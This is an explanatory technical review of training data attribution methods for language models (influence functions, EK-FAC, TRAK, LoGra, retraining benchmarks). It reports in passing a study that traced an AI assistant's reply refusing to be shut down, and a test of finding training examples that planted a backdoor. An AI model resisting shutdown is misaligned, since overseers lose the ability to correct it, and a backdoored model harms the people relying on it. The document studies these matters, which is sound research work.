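# Using Training Data Attribution to Guide Data Augmentation and Explain Generalisation in Language Models

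## What does it mean for training data to influence a model?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the trained model does, called the query. The query may be a sentence the model wrote, its error on a test question, or the activity of one internal component. The result is one number per training example. The idea comes from statistics, where analysts in the 1970s and 1980s wanted to know which data points were distorting a regression line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

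### How a language model learns

A language model is a large function that takes in text and uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training fits the parameters to a body of text. At each step, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives about 1.39. The program then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

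Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a broad corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that went through 365 million web passages (about 160 billion tokens) twice. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted set, such as instructions paired with good answers. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment.

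A model generalises when it applies what it learned to inputs outside its training data. For example, a model can memorise "17 + 25 = 42", but it must generalise to add 18 and 26 if that sum wasn't in its training data. Data augmentation means adding copies, variants or synthetic examples to the training data, usually to help the model generalise better. With millions of examples to choose from, it is hard to know which ones are worth augmenting.

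Some queries concern the model's internal components. Most language models contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Learned weights determine how much comes from each position. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern, so after A B ... A, it predicts B.

### Four questions about one example

Influence is a counterfactual notion. It compares the model that exists with the model that training would have produced had something about one example been different. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write it as

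influence = average of [ B(query; changed model) − B(query; actual model) ]

where B is the measured behaviour and the average runs over the randomness in training. The formula has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that carries the change into the model. Four changes come up again and again:

- **Removal:** what if the example had not been there?
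- **Reweighting:** what if it had counted slightly more?
- **Addition:** what if the model had trained on another copy?
- **Rewriting:** what if the example had had different content?

A model small enough to train by hand shows how much the answers to this question can differ. The model only completes "The capital of Australia is", and it is trained on three sentences, two ending in Canberra and one in Sydney. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so the trained model gives Canberra a probability of two thirds. We then change the Sydney sentence.

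| Change to the Sydney sentence | Probability of Canberra | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | – |
| Remove it | 1.000 | +0.333 |
| Give it slightly more weight | falls at a rate of 0.222 per copy | – |
| Add a second copy | 0.500 | −0.167 |
| Rewrite it to end in Canberra | 1.000 | +0.333 |
| Rewrite it to end in Perth | 0.667 | 0 |

Extrapolating from the reweighting slope gives an effect of 0.222 for adding or removing one whole copy. The actual effect is larger for removal and smaller for addition because the response is nonlinear. The effect of rewriting is even harder to predict. For the same sentence, it can be a third or zero depending on the replacement, so it can't be determined from a score computed on the old wording alone.

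Koh and Liang used the same calculation to estimate the effects of removing and rewriting a training example, treating both as changes in weight. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, and rewriting it moves that weight from the old version to the new one. The estimate is a good approximation as long as the model's response is close to linear over the full change in weight. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that such estimates agree well with actual removal and retraining for logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, but poorly for neural networks.

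Attribution methods can disagree because of approximation error, but two accurate methods can also disagree if they measure the effects of different changes to training. Li and colleagues took a logistic regression classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute each counterfactual accurately, and found that removing training examples ranked them differently from upweighting them. Changing the training process affected the rankings even more. The ranking from one extra gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from an infinitesimal reweighting followed by re-optimisation.

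The choice of behaviour matters just as much. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted wrong answers in the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model and tried to find them by attribution. They scored the search by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 when the query quantity was the model's preference for the answer token, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the accompanying explanation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting examples has larger and steadier effects than reweighting them.

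Differing sign conventions are a smaller problem, but they confuse readers who compare papers. Koh and Liang's score is positive when extra weight on an example raises the test loss. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the opposite, that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It is safer to call an example helpful if giving it extra weight should improve the query quantity, and harmful if doing so should worsen it. A helpful example need not have good content. If the query quantity is the probability of an insult, a training text full of insults may well be helpful. Harmful examples are not always mislabelled either. For one handwritten 7, Koh and Liang found harmful training images that were correctly labelled 7.

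### Causing an output and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". Contributive attribution means looking for training data that led the model to produce an output. Corroborative attribution means looking for sources that support the output, as a citation does. In the paper's running example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the model never trained on it. A training text may also have made the model more likely to give the answer without containing the figure.

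Chang and colleagues measured the difference between stating a fact and influencing a model's prediction of it. They gave their finished 8-billion-parameter model one more training step on a single retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the correct fact rose. This directly tests the effect of adding a sentence to the training data, though only very locally. Sentences that state the fact outright raised the probability by 0.52% on average. The sentences with the highest influence scores raised it by 0.90%, although many of them did not state the fact. An ordinary keyword search was much better than the influence score at finding sentences that state the fact, but the sentences it found raised the probability less, by 0.41%.

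The examples behind such numbers can look odd. For the prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked passage in the pretraining corpus was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned this fact early, so the passages that state it produce only a small gradient at the final checkpoint. They add that some retrieved passages are noise.

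*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two kinds of benchmark. One checks whether an attribution method ranks known supporting examples first, and the other checks whether its scores predict what happens when the model is retrained. Only the second tests influence as a counterfactual.

### Checking scores by retraining

The obvious way to measure an example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except that example. Doing this for each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. For Chang and colleagues' model, that would be more than 365 million pretraining runs.

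Even retraining the model without a passage would not be enough to measure that passage's influence. Two runs on identical data produce different models, because each starts from random parameters and sees the data in a random order, and this variation easily hides the effect of one passage. Averaging over repeated runs helps slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many runs. Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of redundant passages. If two passages state the same fact, removing either may change almost nothing, while removing both changes a great deal. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples usually act as a group, and that their joint effect is often larger than the sum of their separate effects.

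Leaving out many examples at once takes much less compute than leaving them out one at a time, because each training run then provides information about the whole training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method of this kind that needed 4,000 models for 50,000 images, where leave-one-out would have needed 50,001. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used the same principle in *TRAK* to build the now standard test of attribution scores, which they named the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

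1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the query quantity, preferably averaged over several random seeds.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings. Then average over many queries.

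A score of 1 means that the scores put every subset in the right order, and 0 is chance. Suppose there are four training examples with scores A = +3, B = +1, C = 0 and D = −2, positive meaning helpful, and that the query quantity is the probability of a correct answer. Four subsets of two examples each give these (invented) results:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability after retraining | Actual rank |
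|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.52 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 0.58 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one in the top two rows and agree in the others, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula for m subsets is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m × (m² − 1)). Here that gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

With only four subsets, random guessing would score 0.8 or better one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orderings score that high. Real evaluations use far more subsets. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100, with several training runs for each.

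The swap in the top two rows could be seed noise, or it could be real. If B only repeats A, then B adds nothing once A is present, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that. In a more extreme case, two examples each supply one premise, two others each supply a second premise, and the model answers correctly only after training on both premises. Of the six possible pairs of examples, four succeed and two fail. But all four examples are equally valuable and get the same score, so the six sums are identical and can't show which pairs will succeed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that adding up individual scores can discard joint effects. A high LDS is good evidence that the additive scores are useful for predicting the results of retraining, while a low LDS may reflect interactions that no additive score could capture.

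Noise distorts the LDS in a predictable way. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that for ordinary (Pearson) correlation

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the data. For a small image classifier they estimated λ at 3.43. With the customary five runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is 0.50 would then appear to reach only about 0.39, however many subsets the evaluators trained. For GPT-2, an early and small language model, λ was 0.39 and the loss is slight. LDS figures from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare unless someone has corrected them. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and adjust for it, which reproduced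 the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Even so, the test takes so much compute that it is practical only for small models. Evaluating a list of scores for an 8-billion-parameter model would require pretraining it hundreds of times, so Chang and colleagues used one extra training step instead.

### Explaining generalisation and guiding augmentation

Such scores can help show what a model has generalised from. The output alone can't, because a model could produce the same text by rote copying or by something much more abstract. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), if a model spliced together training passages, the most influential passages should be nearly identical to parts of its output, whereas passages related only by theme would point to higher-level concepts. Grosse and colleagues tested this on a reply in which an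 AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", and little else. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

The other reason is practical. A developer who wants more of some ability can copy or paraphrase the examples ranked most helpful, or write new ones like them, and can inspect the most harmful examples for material to drop or repair. Explanation and augmentation rely on the same ranking, so an error in the scores leads to both a wrong account of what the model learned and augmentation based on the wrong examples. Augmenting the data and retraining is also one way to test the explanation.

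Even when attribution explains a model's behaviour, using it to guide augmentation requires separate evidence. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that data which helped to form an ability may have little left to teach once the model has it, while data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites. A developer augmenting a dataset needs to know the effect of adding or rewriting examples, but most scores that are practical to compute estimate the effect of reweighting existing ones.

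## How is an example's influence estimated from a finished model?

Since leave-one-out retraining is infeasible for a large model, most attribution methods start from the finished model and estimate how its parameters would have differed without a given training example. The standard method is Koh and Liang's influence function, which combines the gradient of the query quantity, the gradient of the training example's loss, and the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space.

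### The influence function

Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss L over n examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises this instead:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best parameters θ now depend on ε, and the influence function gives the rate at which they start to move.

1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the average gradient plus ε∇L(z) equals zero.
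2. Differentiate that equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The average gradient changes only because the parameters move, which contributes H dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian. The extra term contributes ∇L(z). Together, H dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0.
3. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
4. By the chain rule, a query quantity Q changes at the rate dQ/dε = −∇QᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

That last expression is the influence score. The example pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L(z), and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the resulting parameter change. This change is large in directions where the loss is flat, because moving that way barely raises the loss on the other examples, and small where the loss curves sharply. The dot product with ∇Q then converts the parameter change into a change in the query quantity. If Q is a loss, a negative score means that the example is helpful. Removing the example changes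 its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect is the score times −1/n.

A model with one parameter, θ, estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is (θ − x)²/2, and the best estimate is 3. At that point the gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so extra weight on 6 raises the estimate at a rate of 3. Removing 6 takes away its weight of 1/3 in the average loss, so the predicted change in the estimate is 3 × (−1/3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The estimate actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. If the query quantity is the loss at 2, it starts at 0.5 with a gradient of 1, so its predicted change is also −1. The true change is −0.375, because the loss falls to 0.125.

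| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.00 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.50 | +0.33 | +0.625 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.375 |

The formula gets every sign right and ranks the three numbers correctly, but it gets every size wrong, for two reasons. First, removing a number also removes its share of the curvature, so the fitted value moves further than the formula predicts. This error shrinks as the dataset grows, because the formula divides by n instead of n − 1. Second, the formula extends the slope of the query loss in a straight line. For the removal of 6, that line falls to −0.5, although a squared error can't be negative.

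The table also shows that 1 is the most helpful number, even though 2 is identical to the query. This is because the estimate is too high, and 1 pulls it down twice as hard as 2 does.

### Making the Hessian usable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. It may not even have an inverse. In a neural network, many parameter settings give the same outputs, so the loss is completely flat in some directions. Since training usually stops before reaching a minimum, the loss may also curve downwards in others. (Bayesian influence functions avoid the inversion altogether, by sampling nearby versions of the model.)

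The Gauss-Newton approximation removes the downward curvature. The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one from the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and the other from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. Gauss-Newton keeps only the first part, which never curves downwards for the usual losses. The drawback is that this treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters.

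Damping reduces the contribution of flat directions by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works as a soft filter. A direction with curvature c keeps a share c/(c + λ) of its undamped contribution. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 keeps 99%, one with curvature 0.1 keeps half, and one with curvature 0.001 keeps about 1%.

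Damping therefore changes the scores as well as making them computable. In the example of the three numbers, λ = 1 would halve every predicted movement. Damping can also change the ranking when a model has more than one parameter. Researchers have no common rule for choosing λ. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set it to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer, while *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used effectively no damping in its main experiments.

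To make the inversion feasible, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. At each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. An older method, K-FAC, therefore estimates one matrix describing how the inputs vary together and another describing how the output gradients vary together, then combines them to approximate the layer's part of the Hessian. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so 16.8 million weights, that part of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 16.8 million each. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

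EK-FAC ignores curvature that links different layers, and the curvature directions it uses are correct only if a layer's inputs and output gradients vary independently. It is also slow, because one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, too much to store for every training example, so the program recomputes all the training gradients for each new batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimated that scoring a billion tokens against 256 queries would take 11,300 GPU-hours for a model of that size.

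### Cheaper scores

The simplest shortcut is to drop the Hessian and take the dot product of the two gradients. In the example of the three numbers, this doesn't change the result, because there is only one direction and its curvature is 1. In a real network, it leaves out the correction for directions that many examples push on, and those directions can dominate the score. TracIn adds up such dot products over several checkpoints. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it also discards how strongly each example pulls. In the example above, it would score 1 and 2 as equally helpful.

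TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, keeps a Hessian but makes it smaller. It multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand. Dot products between the shortened gradients are close to the original ones on average, and the error falls as the number of dimensions rises. TRAK then inverts the Hessian in this smaller space. It also replaces the network with a logistic regression on the shortened gradients, which predicts the log-odds of the correct answer. This assumes that the network is close to linear. Reducing the projection error by adding dimensions takes a lot of memory, because for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4,000 dimensions the random matrix alone would fill 128 terabytes.

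LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced, needs about one gigabyte for the same job. It uses the same gradient structure as EK-FAC. At each token, it shortens the layer's input and the output gradient separately before multiplying them, so it never has to form the full gradient. It stores the shortened gradients on disk once (3.5 terabytes for a billion tokens) and compares them with any later query. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoGra processed about 79,000 pairs of query and training text per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC. It misses any influence outside the directions it keeps, and it did slightly worse than EK-FAC in retraining checks on GPT-2.

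At larger scale, Choe and colleagues could only inspect the results by eye. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a pitch for a device that controls dreams, the text ranked most influential was an article about inducing lucid dreams. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top-ranked texts often had no obvious connection to the output. Choe and colleagues suggest that incoherent outputs have uninformative gradients, that their sample of web text may have lacked anything relevant, or that the connection is real but people wouldn't notice it. They only presumed that the sample overlapped with the models' training data, so a plausible match doesn't prove that the model trained on that text.

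Even the good matches appeared only after they corrected for gradient size. Before that, the top of the ranking often consisted of outliers with very large gradients, which score highly for many different queries. They normalised each score by the example's influence on itself to prevent this. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used on their 8-billion-parameter model, adjusts the gradients of the example and the query for curvature and then scales them to the same length. Examples that are specific to the query then rank higher, but the score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example. An example with a large, general effect ranks lower even if the model would be very different without it.

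Liu and colleagues compared scores from several of these methods with the effects of actually removing examples. They trained three models further on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. They kept the data in the same order so that random variation between runs could not hide the effect. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the true changes in loss on 64 other passages, and the time taken to compute the scores.

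| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, shortened gradients | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (289 s) | 0.37 (368 s) |

The scores clearly carry information about single passages, even in a model with 7 billion parameters, but at a correlation of 0.4 many passages are still ranked in the wrong order. Shortening the gradients did not lower the correlation on GPT-2, but lowered it by a quarter on OLMo-3. The three models come from different families and each had one training run, so the decline with model size is only suggestive. The set-up also favours methods of this kind, because training lasted just 16 updates and the parameters stayed close to the values at which the gradients were measured. On GPT-2, SOURCE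 and MAGIC, which follow the training run, did better than every method in the table.

### What the score means for a neural network

The derivation assumed that training reached the only minimum and that the Hessian had an inverse. Neural networks break all of these assumptions. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared the estimates with the results of retraining on image classifiers and other networks. They found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, whether training had penalised large weights, and the test example used as the query.

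Bae, Ng and colleagues accepted the mismatch with retraining and asked where it came from. They split it into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula starts from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the parameters near their old values.
- Training stopped before it reached a minimum.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The program inverts the Hessian only approximately.

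The linear approximation and the inexact inversion contributed little to the gap. Most of it came from the other three sources, which suggests that the formula gives a good estimate of a different quantity from the one measured by retraining.

They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

average of D(θ; zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² + ε L(z, θ)

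where θ̂ stands for the finished parameters and D measures how far the model's output on a training example has moved from the finished model's output. (For a language model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) So the question is how the finished model would change if it had to fit z slightly better or worse, while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they are now. When ε is zero, the finished model is automatically the best solution, whether or not training had converged. The formula therefore no longer needs the assumption that networks break. Following the slope from there gives exactly the influence function with Gauss-Newton curvature and damping.

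For the three numbers with λ = 1, the response function moves the estimate from 3 to 2.4 when the weight on 6 is removed, and the influence function predicts 2.5. The two nearly agree, but both are far from the 1.5 that retraining gives. Bae and colleagues argue that the response function is still good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is fair when the aim is to learn which data a finished model depends on. The response function is less useful for deciding what to train the next model on, because that decision depends on the effect of retraining.

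### Failures on language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), by Zhe Li and three co-authors, gives a mostly negative answer. The paper tests the plain gradient dot product and two approximations of the inverse Hessian, DataInf and LiSSA, on three tasks: finding harmful examples in the training data, tracing an output to training examples of the same class, and identifying the examples that planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). All the influence methods did poorly.

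The paper gives three causes. The approximations to the inverse Hessian are inaccurate for models of this size. Fine-tuning may not have converged, which would make the formula's starting point wrong. Most fundamentally, a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour, so a method that measures parameter changes can miss changes in behaviour.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that those experiments used default settings, which average the scores over all layers. Averaging lets opposite contributions cancel and lets one layer with large scores dominate the average. They put wrong labels into eight language-understanding datasets, tested models up to Mistral 7B, removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful, and retrained. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than scores from the first layers,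 which earlier research had recommended. Summing the layers' rankings, or taking a vote across layers, often worked better than averaging the scores.

So at least part of the failure came from how the tests combined the scores. Better averaging does not resolve the objections about convergence and behaviour, but EK-FAC did predict changes in OLMo-3's loss, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Li and co-authors did not test EK-FAC, and their tasks measured how well methods find known examples, which is different from predicting the result of retraining.

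### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

Tests of this kind have given conflicting results, partly because each uses different data, questions and models. In October 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the training data at a time. The paper uses Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on invented facts. The model can't have learned these facts in pretraining, so the documents that state them are the only possible source.

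One task teaches made-up functions. Each function is a new token that returns the same answer token for every input. The documents come in seven styles, such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. Every query has the form "The output of f(67) is", a phrase that no document contains. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For instance, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, and its other properties don't matter. The queries use new words for the objects and new combinations of properties, so the model has to apply the rule. With at least five documents per function and no misleading text, the model answered every function question correctly. On the sorting task, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

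The experimenters then varied how many documents stated each fact. In one version of the function task, they also added distractors, single lines in exactly the same form as the query that end in the right answer token but describe a different function. If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of those documents that appear among its N top-ranked documents. The table gives recall for 50 facts. The last two columns are averages over different numbers of documents per fact.

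| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| LoGra | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
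| BM25 (word matching) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Repeating a fact across more documents lowered recall for the gradient methods that had worked at all, and all of these methods failed when distractors were added. The effect of repetition is hard to interpret because training always took about 1,000 steps. The model therefore trained on each document 200 times when a fact had one document, but only four times when it had fifty. The fall in recall reflects both the larger number of documents and the fewer exposures to each. Adding distractors did not change how often the model trained on each original document, so their effect is easier to interpret.

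BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It found nearly all the relevant documents in seconds on an ordinary processor, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on a GPU. But the task suits BM25 very well, because each function has a unique name that appears in its documents and in the query, and each rule has its own vocabulary. The result shows that the text contained the link and the gradient methods failed to pick it up, but not that word matching measures influence.

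### Why confident tokens disappear

A document's score is normally an average over all of its tokens, so the few tokens that state the fact get lost among a couple of hundred others. The benchmark paper calls this dilution. The usual loss makes it worse because the gradient shrinks at the tokens the model has learned to predict.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Both depend on the parameters only through p, so by the chain rule each gradient is the derivative with respect to p, times ∇p:

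- cross-entropy: −(1/p) ∇p
- negative log-odds: −[1/p + 1/(1 − p)] ∇p = −[1/(p(1 − p))] ∇p

Dividing one by the other gives

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the length by 1 − p. This halves the gradient at p = 0.5 and reduces it to one hundredth at p = 0.99. A model that has learned the suitcase rule assigns high probability to the word "Birch" at the end of the rule, so that word contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Tokens the model still predicts poorly, such as the names of the objects, contribute far more. This fits Chang and colleagues' suggestion that facts a model learned early leave only small gradients at the end of training.

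For one query about a sorting rule, a document that stated the rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy. Under negative log-odds it ranked 12th, and the highest-scoring words were now those that gave the outcome.

The second remedy is to score a document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test of the dot product, on functions with distractors and 50 documents each, recall started at 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. The next table shows average recall before and after both changes.

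| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

Across the six methods that allow both changes, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points. With both changes, the plain dot product does as well as EK-FAC on the functions but not on the rules, where more of the text matters.

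Distractors did so much damage partly because they are short. Averaging divides by the number of tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while a real document has about 240. With log-odds, the dot product reached a recall of 0.05 when averaging over tokens and 0.85 when summing over them. TrackStar may have failed to recover for a similar reason, since scaling every gradient to the same norm could also favour short documents, but this was not checked. TRAK already uses log-odds, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence in the document's tokens. This factor was about 0.18 for distractors and below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, so TRAK ranked a distractor first for every query.

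The benchmark also has limits. All the answers are single tokens, and fine-tuning reduced the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. The models may therefore be more overfitted to their training documents, and more confident about them, than normal language models. If so, correcting for confidence should help less with normal models.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* checks this with a retraining experiment on real facts. The paper fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples from an existing dataset and picked 50 facts that the model had learned. For each method, it removed the 11,522 examples ranked highest for those facts, trained again, and measured how far accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means the method found data the model needed.

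| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, original score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| Top-ranked by dot product | 7 points | 22 points |
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 15 points | – |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 points | – |

Log-odds helped every gradient method here too, while keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference. BM25 found 76% of the examples labelled as stating the facts, yet removing the examples it selected did much less damage than removing those EK-FAC selected. Removing every labelled example did even less damage, so the model evidently learned much of what it needed from examples that don't state the fact. With log-odds scores, removal also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, so some of the influential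 examples teach the general form of an answer. Those examples are among the most interesting for understanding what a model generalises from, and a keyword search would miss many of them.

Log-odds predict retraining better than the training loss does, even though the model was trained on cross-entropy and the derivation calls for the gradient of that loss. A plausible explanation is that the finished model's gradients poorly reflect earlier training. A token with a tiny gradient at the end may have had a large one when the model first learned it, and using log-odds restores some of that weight.

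### How far the methods agree

The methods approximate the same thing in different ways, so ideally they would produce similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate model's text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), or shared words.

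Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed, and the pattern was similar for every model. Rank correlations between gradient and embedding scores were negligible. The methods disagreed partly because they respond to different kinds of similarity. BM25 often matched examples because they shared a prompt template. Gradients, internal activity and embeddings often grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date, although the two share neither topic nor wording.

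More surprisingly, plain gradient similarity and an influence function with an approximate Hessian also had a negligible rank correlation. Yet when Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, accuracy was consistently above 75% if both methods used the same kind of information, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that methods can agree about pairs of documents even when they disagree about the whole ranking.

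Another possible explanation is that the two methods agree on some queries and give opposite rankings on others. Their predictor fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as a perfect prediction. Such a mix would therefore produce high accuracy with an average correlation near zero. If this explanation is right, a developer who replaced an influence function with the dot product to save compute would sometimes mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful ones.

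## How is influence traced through a training run?

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives an example the same score whether the model trained on it in the first step or the last. Real training has an order and a finite length, and its result depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Developers also train language models in stages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out that a second stage may partly erase what the model learned in the first, while an influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are the best for all of it.

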